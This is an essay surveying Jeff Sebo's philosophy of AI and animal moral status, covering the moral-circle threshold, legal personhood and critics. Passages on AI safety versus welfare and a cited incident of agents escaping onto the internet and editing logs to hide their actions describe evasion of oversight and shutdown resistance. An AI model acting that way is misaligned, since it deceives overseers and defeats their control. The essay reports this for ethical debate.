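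The other route to moral status is robust agency, the capacity to pursue goals through certain advanced forms of planning, reasoning or action selection. Long and colleagues distinguish three levels. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions, like a smoker who wants a cigarette and goes to buy one. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own desires, as when the smoker wishes he didn't want to smoke. A rational agent can ask whether its desires and actions are justified, and adopt rules for itself. On some views, an agent of one of these kinds matters morally even if it feels nothing.

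This widens the account of agency in Sebo's work on animals, in which perceptual agents had experiences by definition. It is also in slight tension with his view that sentience is probably the only basis of moral status, but he is not certain of that view, so he can still include the agency route. AI systems may acquire agency more easily than sentience, since companies want systems that can plan and act, while few set out to build systems that feel.

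### When caution points both ways

The largest difference from the animal case is in the consequences of mistakes. For animals, Long and colleagues think under-attribution is often far worse than over-attribution, so it makes sense to err on the side of caution. If crabs feel pain, boiling them alive causes a great deal of suffering, whereas people would lose only some convenience by stopping if crabs turned out to feel nothing.

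Both mistakes could be grave with AI. Under-attribution could quickly harm a vast number of beings, because a company can run many copies of a system it has trained. Over-attribution could divert money and care from humans and animals who need them. It could also lead people to give AI systems legal and political rights, which the systems might use against human interests. A right not to be switched off would protect a system that can suffer, but it might also protect a dangerous one that feels nothing.

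Sebo's position on the risks of over- and under-attributing moral status seems to have shifted. In 2023 he and Long acknowledged both risks but suggested that under-attribution might be worse overall, for AI as well as for animals. The 2024 report does not claim this for AI. The change brings him closer to critics such as John Danaher, who had worried about including too many beings. However, the report had ten authors and may reflect what they could all accept.

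Intuition is not much help, because it errs in both directions. Long and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people attribute minds more readily to things that have eyes, look cute or move at a human pace, and less readily when they think about the mechanism behind the behaviour. People who profit from using a being also have a motive to see it as an object. So the public might care too much about a charming chatbot and too little about a trading algorithm, even if the algorithm were the better candidate for consciousness.

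Since the authors could not tell companies simply to be cautious, they gave them procedural advice:

1. **Acknowledge.** Treat AI welfare as a serious and difficult issue in public and internal statements, and make sure that language models do the same in their answers.
2. **Assess.** Develop ways of estimating how likely a system is to be a welfare subject, and which policies would be good or bad for it.
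3. **Prepare.** Draw up policies for treating such systems with appropriate concern, borrowing from AI safety frameworks, research ethics and public consultation.

These steps require little of a company and don't commit it to a view of its products, which helps explain how ten people with different views could endorse them. They also leave the harder decisions for later. A company that followed all three and concluded that its model had a 15% chance of being sentient would still not know whether it would be wrong to delete the model.

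### Safety, public opinion and the law

Long and Sebo took up one of those decisions with Toni Sims, who has worked with Sebo on both animals and AI, in "Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?" (2025). Safety researchers confine AI systems, monitor them, deceive them in tests, alter their values and shut them down. Doing any of this to a human would raise serious ethical questions. The three concluded that safety and welfare are in moderately strong tension, and that researchers should look first for measures that serve both. In the 2023 paper, Sebo and Long had put more weight on the hope that safety and welfare would support each other, partly because systems trained on human behaviour might learn from seeing humans mistreat AI.

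Sebo also joined a survey that Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues published in 2025 as "Subjective Experience in AI Systems". They questioned 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public about when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median answers were:

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
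| Chance that they will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The researchers' figure for 2034 is 250 times the threshold in the 2023 paper. It is weak evidence about consciousness itself, because people can know how to build a language model without knowing what consciousness requires, but it is better evidence that Sebo and Long's empirical premise is not a fringe view in the field. More respondents supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

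In "Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood" (2025), Sebo extended the argument that he and other philosophers had made for chimpanzees. He argued that the law's existing ways of deciding who is a person and handling risk, taken together, imply that insects and AI systems should count as legal persons too. Different legal persons can hold different rights, so an AI system might have a right against needless suffering without having the right to vote. By March 2026, Sebo was working with others on papers about preparing for AI personhood and about whether AI systems should have economic rights. That year he wrote an op-ed on AI and free speech in Minnesota with the legal scholar Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon, according to the *Public writing* page of his website.

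### Inside the companies

In February 2025 Sebo and Long presented the 2024 report to its intended audience at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Sebo returned to Google in July and November to discuss what research should come next. Kyle Fish, one of the report's main authors, had worked on it at Eleos before joining Anthropic in autumn 2024 as its first AI welfare researcher.

Anthropic has since partly followed the report's advice. Its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves open whether Claude is a moral patient. When the company retired Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog. It is hard to say how much the report influenced these steps. Long and colleagues quote Samuel Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had already urged the company to lay the groundwork for commitments on AI welfare.

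### The critics of 2026

Several writers attacked the idea of AI welfare or AI rights in 2026. They had broader targets than Sebo, but their objections apply to his work to different degrees.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in "The Mythology of Conscious AI" (2026) that consciousness is more likely to depend on life than on computation. If he is right, the consciousness route fails for any AI system running on ordinary computers. Sebo and Long can reply that their table allows for this by giving an 80% chance that consciousness needs something biological. They can also quote Seth, who wrote in 2023 that it would be unwise to dismiss conscious AI, even if it is unlikely. The first reply is weakened by the fact that anyone who raises that chance to 81% and accepts the table's other figures falls below the threshold. But those other figures are deliberately sceptical. Someone who saw a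 10% chance that there was no obstacle other than biology would have to be more than 99% sure of Seth's view to fall below the threshold.

The philosopher Tim Crane (2026), responding to Birch in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, argues that appealing to computational functionalism begs the question, because whether computation could produce a mind is the point in dispute. The 2024 report does not assume that functionalism is true, but its example treats 30–50% as a reasonable credence. Someone who agrees with Crane might see no reason to go that high. Even so, if a system had a 40% chance of being conscious given functionalism, that person's credence in functionalism would have to be below 0.25% to bring the system's chance of being conscious under one in a thousand.

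In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead Microsoft AI, criticizes Anthropic for training Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. He argues that Claude's expressions of uncertainty are therefore not evidence of anything. Sebo and Long would agree with much of this, because they too distrust what chatbots say about themselves. In "The Emotional Alignment Design Policy" (2026), Sebo and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argue that companies should design AI systems so that people's emotional reactions fit the systems' actual moral status, which would rule out making a mindless chatbot seem to suffer.

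But Suleyman's objection does count against one piece of the report's advice. Training models to treat AI welfare as a serious issue makes their statements on the subject even less useful as evidence. A company could reduce this problem by having its models describe the debate among experts and say nothing about any feelings of their own.

Suleyman also fears that a system that believed it had rights would be impossible to control. He cites an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise their score on a benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, escaped onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. Sebo and Long cannot dismiss this fear, because they have conceded that safety and welfare are in tension. But the incident also lends some support to the robust agency route. Systems that coordinate, plan and deceive do some of what intentional agents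 do, although Suleyman insists that they have no underlying motivations.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) offer a possible legal answer to the worry about control. They argue that even if US law recognised some AI systems as persons with fundamental rights, it would still allow humans to suspend a dangerous one, provided they kept its weights and state so that they could restart it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This reply is useful if the off-switch works, but a court order would not stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

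The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre disagree most directly with Sebo, because they oppose the legal status he defends. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they argue that human-like rights require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel strongly good or bad. They doubt that current AI systems are conscious, and argue that even a conscious swarm of agents would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. They also warn that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. At least four US states already prohibit AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run alone.

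Their argument about consciousness weakens the case for AI personhood more than the case for AI welfare. A brief pain would still be bad for a being with no lasting self, and most people don't ask whether a mouse has an enduring identity before deciding that it is wrong to hurt it. Sebo can therefore accept much of what they say about human-like rights and still hold that an AI system might have interests.

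The slippery-slope warning is harder for Sebo to answer. He can say that legal personhood need not bring property rights or votes, but companies gained many rights once the law recognised them as persons. An AI system could also press for more rights far more persistently than a chimpanzee could. How likely this is to happen depends more on courts and legislatures than on philosophy.

Sebo and these two critics might still agree on what to build. Hoel and Aguirre recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If engineers knew how to make them, companies could avoid both under-attribution and over-attribution. But engineers would first need to know which features produce consciousness, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, rejects the shortcut of assuming that machines can't be conscious merely because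 they are made of silicon.

Sebo's recent work has become more empirical. He describes his 2026 essay "A Philosopher's Guide to AI Welfare" as a guide to studying the subject empirically. In a talk from the same year, *Next Steps for AI Welfare Research*, he set three priorities: methods for finding evidence of consciousness, sentience and agency in AI systems; research on what experts and the public believe; and frameworks for governance. Two sequels to the 2024 report and a paper with Chalmers and others on how to count digital minds were still in preparation in March 2026. Counting digital minds requires deciding whether a thousand copies of one model are a thousand possible subjects or one.

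## How to weigh many uncertain minds: The Moral Circle and its critics

*The Moral Circle: Who Matters, What Matters, and Why* (2025) is a short book for general readers that joins Sebo's work on animals to his work on AI. In *'The Moral Circle': A Riveting Expansion of Ethical Concerns*, he told Marc Bekoff that he started it in June 2022, when the two news stories that open it broke. These were the court ruling against Happy the elephant and Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. Hardly anyone doubted that Happy could suffer, so the judges were arguing about what she was owed under the law, whereas people doubted that LaMDA was a being that could be owed anything.

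### From a small chance to moral consideration

Sebo starts from two premises that he expects nearly everyone to accept. One is that a being matters if it can consciously feel good and bad states and consciously pursue its own goals. The other is that people should reduce and repair the harms they cause to others where they can. A reader can accept both without deciding whether sentience alone is enough for moral status, or whether morality is mainly about welfare, rights or character. Sebo (2024), in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, summarises the rest of the argument, which has four steps:

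1. If a being has at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering, people should give it some consideration in decisions that affect it.
2. All vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems have at least that chance.
3. If there is a non-negligible chance that people are wronging such beings, they should take that into account too.
4. Human activity now affects beings all over the world, so people can no longer simply leave others alone.

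Sebo and Robert Long had used the same threshold for AI systems. Sebo's example for the third step is a lake that many people pollute together, where the risk to the animals should count against the practice even if it is only one factor among many. The fourth step matters most to readers who think that morality only forbids harm, because they might otherwise accept that insects matter and conclude that they need do nothing about it.

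Sebo told Norton Learning Blog's *Who Matters* (2026) that his core case is that nobody can currently rule out sentience in insects and AI systems, not that they are definitely sentient. His chapter titles are bolder, including "If you might matter, we should assume you do". Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong point out in their review essay *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that nobody could follow such advice literally. A one in a trillion chance of harm is no reason to assume the harm will happen, and some possible harms exclude each other, since a victim can't both die now and suffer later. In his own summary, Sebo asks only for "at least some" consideration and leaves open whether a being more likely to matter should get more.

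Later in 2025 he returned to something close to the expected value principle in an essay for the magazine Aeon, written with Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who has worked at Oxford. *The ant you can save* (Sebo and Mogensen, 2025) argues that protection should get stronger as the probability of sentience and moral status rises. It begins with an ant struggling in a puddle and separates three questions that people tend to conflate: whether ants are sentient, whether only sentient beings deserve concern, and what policies people could sustain. Tipping a leaf into the puddle takes a few seconds, so even a modest chance of sentience seems enough to justify it, while closing an industry would require a higher probability or a greater harm.

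### Do humans always come first?

Sebo uses the term "human exceptionalism" for the view that humans always take priority over nonhumans. He had already criticised it in a 2022 Aeon essay that started from the use of pigs as organ donors. People usually defend it by appealing to capacities (a human has more to lose than a pig) or to relationships (human lives are bound up with each other). Sebo accepts that either can justify putting humans first in many cases, but denies that they always do.

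The appeal to capacities depends on how one compares lives. In the extract from the book in Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle*, Sebo asks readers to imagine running an animal rescue centre. They can save an elephant or an ant, and then ten elephants or ten million ants. To choose, they have to decide whether an elephant has more at stake than an ant, given its more complex brain and longer life, and whether small stakes add up across individuals. Sebo stays neutral on both questions. He can afford to, because no combination of answers always puts humans first. The table shows this with a human in the elephant's place, supposing that ants and some future AI system are sentient and leaving relationships aside:

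| | Stakes add up across individuals | Stakes do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| **Beings with a higher capacity for welfare have more at stake** | Enough ants outweigh a human | A human outweighs any number of ants, but an AI system with a higher capacity than a human outweighs any number of humans |
| **Every life has equal stakes** | Two ants outweigh a human | An ant and a human tie |

So refusing to add up small stakes, to keep ants from collectively outweighing humans, makes the problem of a very large AI mind worse. One could still say that humans have crossed the only threshold that matters and that nothing can cross a higher one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call a view of this kind "suspiciously convenient".

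Sebo gives relationships more weight. He thinks people may favour their families, those they are better able to help, and those they have harmed, although the last group includes a great many farmed animals. He also thinks people have to look after themselves to be able to help others, and he applies this to the whole species, which he describes as "still at an early stage in our education and development". For now he recommends policies that benefit humans and nonhumans together, such as ending factory farming and developing AI slowly. But he thinks that if humans could ever sustainably devote most of their resources to nonhumans, they might have a duty to do so.

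Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find this too gentle. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh those of humans, they write, then asking people to favour themselves somewhat less is like advising a slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less. They also complain that Sebo doesn't say in the book whether to save a human stranger or ten million ants. Sebo's best reply is that people know little about how to help insects and could not sustain large sacrifices for them. That is a good reason for restraint, but it makes human priority depend on human ignorance, which will disappoint anyone who wanted a principled reason for it. One of the two critics is tempted to give up human priority, while the other would sooner revise any principle that requires giving it up.

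Sebo closes the book with a thought experiment modelled on one by John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Sebo imagines that digital minds rule the world and are unsure whether biological minds matter. Few readers would want them to assume that biological minds don't. The thought experiment shows what a wrongly excluded being could lose, but it doesn't help readers estimate how likely an ant is to be conscious, because they already know that they themselves are.

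### The rebugnant conclusion

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), Sebo dealt with the ants more directly. For simplicity, he assumed classical utilitarianism, under which the right action is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. The title is a pun on the "repugnant conclusion" of Derek Parfit, who had been on Sebo's dissertation committee.

Parfit's problem starts with a choice between a million people who have a million units of pleasure each and two million who have 999,999 each. Many people prefer the larger population, since everyone in it is nearly as happy and there is almost twice as much pleasure. Each further trade doubles the population again and takes one more unit from each person. The total keeps growing until everyone is down to one or two units, which leaves an unimaginably large population whose lives are barely worth living. In the book, Sebo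 pictures them listening to Muzak and eating potatoes all day. Someone who accepted every trade seems committed to preferring this world to the first one, a conclusion Parfit found repugnant.

Sebo's version replaces the barely happy people with ants. If the ants would have more total pleasure than the humans, a utilitarian should choose the ants, other things being equal. This is harder to accept than Parfit's version because there may be no humans left, but easier in that an ant with one unit of pleasure may be doing as well as an ant can, while Parfit's potato-eaters lack almost everything that makes a human life good.

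A utilitarian who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject some assumption, such as that human and ant welfare are comparable, that the world with the most pleasure is best, or that people must always bring about the best world. Sebo would rather accept the conclusion than reject any of these assumptions. The alternatives have strange results too. For instance, if welfare can't be added up across individuals, a future with ten very happy people seems better than one with ten billion happy people.

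He also distrusts the intuition against the ants, because people are self-interested, find it hard to empathise with small animals and cannot picture large numbers. This is a fair warning, but it proves less than he needs, because biased people would reject the rebugnant conclusion whether it were true or false.

In practice, Sebo doubts that utilitarians will have to fill the world with insects any time soon. Many insects have huge numbers of young, most of which die early, so it would be hard to ensure that the extra lives were good. Humanity's survival also affects how many beings can live well in the distant future, which gives utilitarians a reason to look after humans first. But he admits that this reasoning leads to another surprising conclusion, that over billions of years the best use of human power might be to build vast solar-powered networks of happy artificial minds.

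Climate change is his example of how the problem could arise sooner. A warmer world may favour small animals over large ones. If small animals' lives are good on balance, warming could raise total welfare in the short term, and if their lives are bad, it could lower it. A utilitarian might still oppose warming because it endangers humanity's long-term future. Sebo stresses that this is only a possibility, but on his view anyone assessing farming, deforestation or construction should also ask how it would affect the welfare of small animals.

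### When the chances are tiny

The discussion so far has assumed that the ants are sentient. In a harder case, which Sebo calls "Pascal's bugging", the beings are extremely numerous and almost certainly feel nothing. The name comes from "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. A mugger asks for $10 and promises to return with a larger sum. The victim refuses, so the mugger promises more and more. Each promise is less believable, but if the sums grow faster than their probability falls, a victim who decides by multiplying probability by value will eventually pay.

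The following example uses invented figures. A council can afford to clean up one of three polluted sites. The benefit to one human counts as 1.

| Site | Who lives there | Chance that they are sentient | Benefit to each if sentient | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1,000 humans | 100% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Meadow | 10 billion insects | 20% | 1/100,000 | 20,000 |
| Field | 10²⁰ microbes | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 100,000 |

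On these figures, the council should clean the field and leave the town polluted. If it ignored probabilities below one in a thousand, it could disregard the microbes, but the meadow would still outweigh the town by twenty to one. That is because there are so many insects, and their 20% chance isn't small. So the complaint that Sebo lets very small probabilities dictate action applies to the microbes but not to the insects.

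Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, so acting on a probability that small is not absurd in itself. But a precaution against a one-in-a-million accident will probably save someone over millions of flights. The microbes' chances don't average out in this way, because if one of them feels nothing, almost certainly none of them does. The council would be making a single bet with a 999,999 in a million chance of helping nobody.

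Sebo has not fully settled what to do about such bets. In the 2023 paper he considers dropping the rule that every possibility counts, however unlikely, but he thinks it would be rash to say that microbes have no chance of being sentient. He finds it more plausible that their expected welfare is too low to outweigh that of other animals, though that depends on the figures. In the book he argues only for counting beings whose chance is above one in a thousand and leaves the one in a million case open. This protects the book's main argument from Pascal's bugging but creates an awkward boundary, since it is hard to see why a being with a chance of one in 999 should count when one with a chance of one in 1,001 might not.

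His practical replies can also change the result. Suppose the council has only a one in 200 chance of making insects or microbes any better off, because nobody knows what is good for them. The expected benefits fall to 100 for the meadow and 500 for the field, and the town wins. If research raised that chance to one in ten, the benefits would rise to 2,000 and 10,000, and the town would lose again. Sebo writes that having no knowledge or power at all might excuse people from considering microbes, but having very little is just another factor to include in the calculation.

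### Comparing welfare across bodies and hardware

The table's benefit figures are the hardest to estimate. If each insect gained a hundredth of what the table assumes, the meadow would score 200, well below the town. No existing measurement can show which figure is closer to the truth.

Sebo cites an informal estimate that there are between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons on Earth, mostly in small land arthropods (such as insects), fish and nematodes. Eight billion people with about 86 billion neurons each have less than 1% of that total. But he warns against using neuron counts to measure welfare, because an animal with ten times as many neurons as another might be capable of five times as much welfare, or twenty times as much. Lifespan is no more reliable, because some brains work faster than others and may fit more experience into a second.

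Comparisons between animals and machines are harder still. In the last version of the rescue case, half of the elephants and ants are made of silicon. A biologist comparing an ordinary elephant with an ordinary ant can rely on their shared evolutionary origin and similar material, but neither helps with a silicon elephant. In "Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons" (2024), Sebo and Bob Fischer, a philosopher who has worked on comparing welfare between species, were cautiously optimistic that people could make some of these comparisons responsibly. Speed could make a large difference. If a digital mind ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, an hour of pain might count as one hour or as a thousand. Sebo's *curriculum vitae* lists a forthcoming paper with Fischer on multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options that score differently on several measures.

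These comparisons matter more if the requirements for moral status are minimal, a possibility Sebo raises in "What if the Bar for Moral Standing Is Low?" (2025). In *The Moral Circle* he observes that plants, fungi, microbes and chatbots can all, at least minimally, detect what helps or harms them and pursue goals. If that were enough for moral status, or if consciousness were very common, nearly every living thing and much software would be in the circle. Knowing that a being was in the circle would then be of very little help in deciding what to do, and decisions would depend almost entirely on how much weight to give each being, which nobody can yet measure.

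In *Expanding the "moral circle". How far?*, Semplici (2026) asks whether the bar for entering the moral circle should be higher, and whether membership presupposes some experience of embodied agency and responsibility. Requiring a body would exclude chatbots but not insects. Requiring responsibility would exclude both, but also infants. Sebo and his co-authors raised the same objection to the social contract view of personhood in the chimpanzee case.

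### Reviewers, and the case of the shrimp

Joshua Gellers reviewed the book for *Science* in *Morality in a more-than-human world* (2025). He found it clear and careful, but questioned its reliance on contested philosophical ideas and noted how far it departs from relational ethics. Sebo has a good answer to the first criticism, since he designed the argument for people who disagree about sentience and moral theory. His answer to the second is weaker, because he mostly uses relationships to decide how much priority a being gets once it is in the circle, while many relational ethicists think relationships help determine who is in the circle. He could treat their theory as one more view with some chance of being right, but a relational ethicist may object to having it weighed that way.

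Mark Epstein, in The New York Times, found the book didactic and prescriptive, and said its frequent italics made it feel more like a lecture than a dialogue. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong made the opposite complaint, that its mild phrasing conceals how radical it is. Both complaints have some basis, since Sebo uses chapter titles to tell readers what to assume but declines to say whether ten million ants outweigh ten elephants.

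Michael Marshall liked the book more, calling it "crisply argued" in his *New Scientist* review, but he wondered whether it was timely when so many people are still struggling for human rights. Sebo can reply that the policies he favours would help humans too. That reply works for factory farming, which harms animals and also contributes to pandemics and climate change, but it doesn't help a donor who has to choose between giving $100 to help people and giving it to help animals.

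A fundraising campaign offered donors that choice in November 2025. More than thirty writers on the newsletter platform Substack supported shrimp welfare and about ten supported GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, according to FarmKind's *About International Shrimpact Day*. As part of the campaign, Sebo debated Lyman Stone, a public policy researcher who wants people to have more children, and Peter Singer moderated. Sebo defended the motion "Donating to help shrimp is a good idea". The wording made his side easier to defend, because helping shrimp can be a good idea even if it is no better than giving cash to a poor family.

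Sebo's threshold and Jonathan Birch's method also give different answers about shrimp. Birch counts some shrimps as sentience candidates, but he classes penaeid shrimps, the group that includes the most widely farmed species, as a research priority instead because the evidence about them is thinner. A donor who followed Birch might fund studies of penaeid shrimps before funding changes to how farms treat them, while a donor who followed Sebo would give their welfare some weight immediately if she thought they had at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering.
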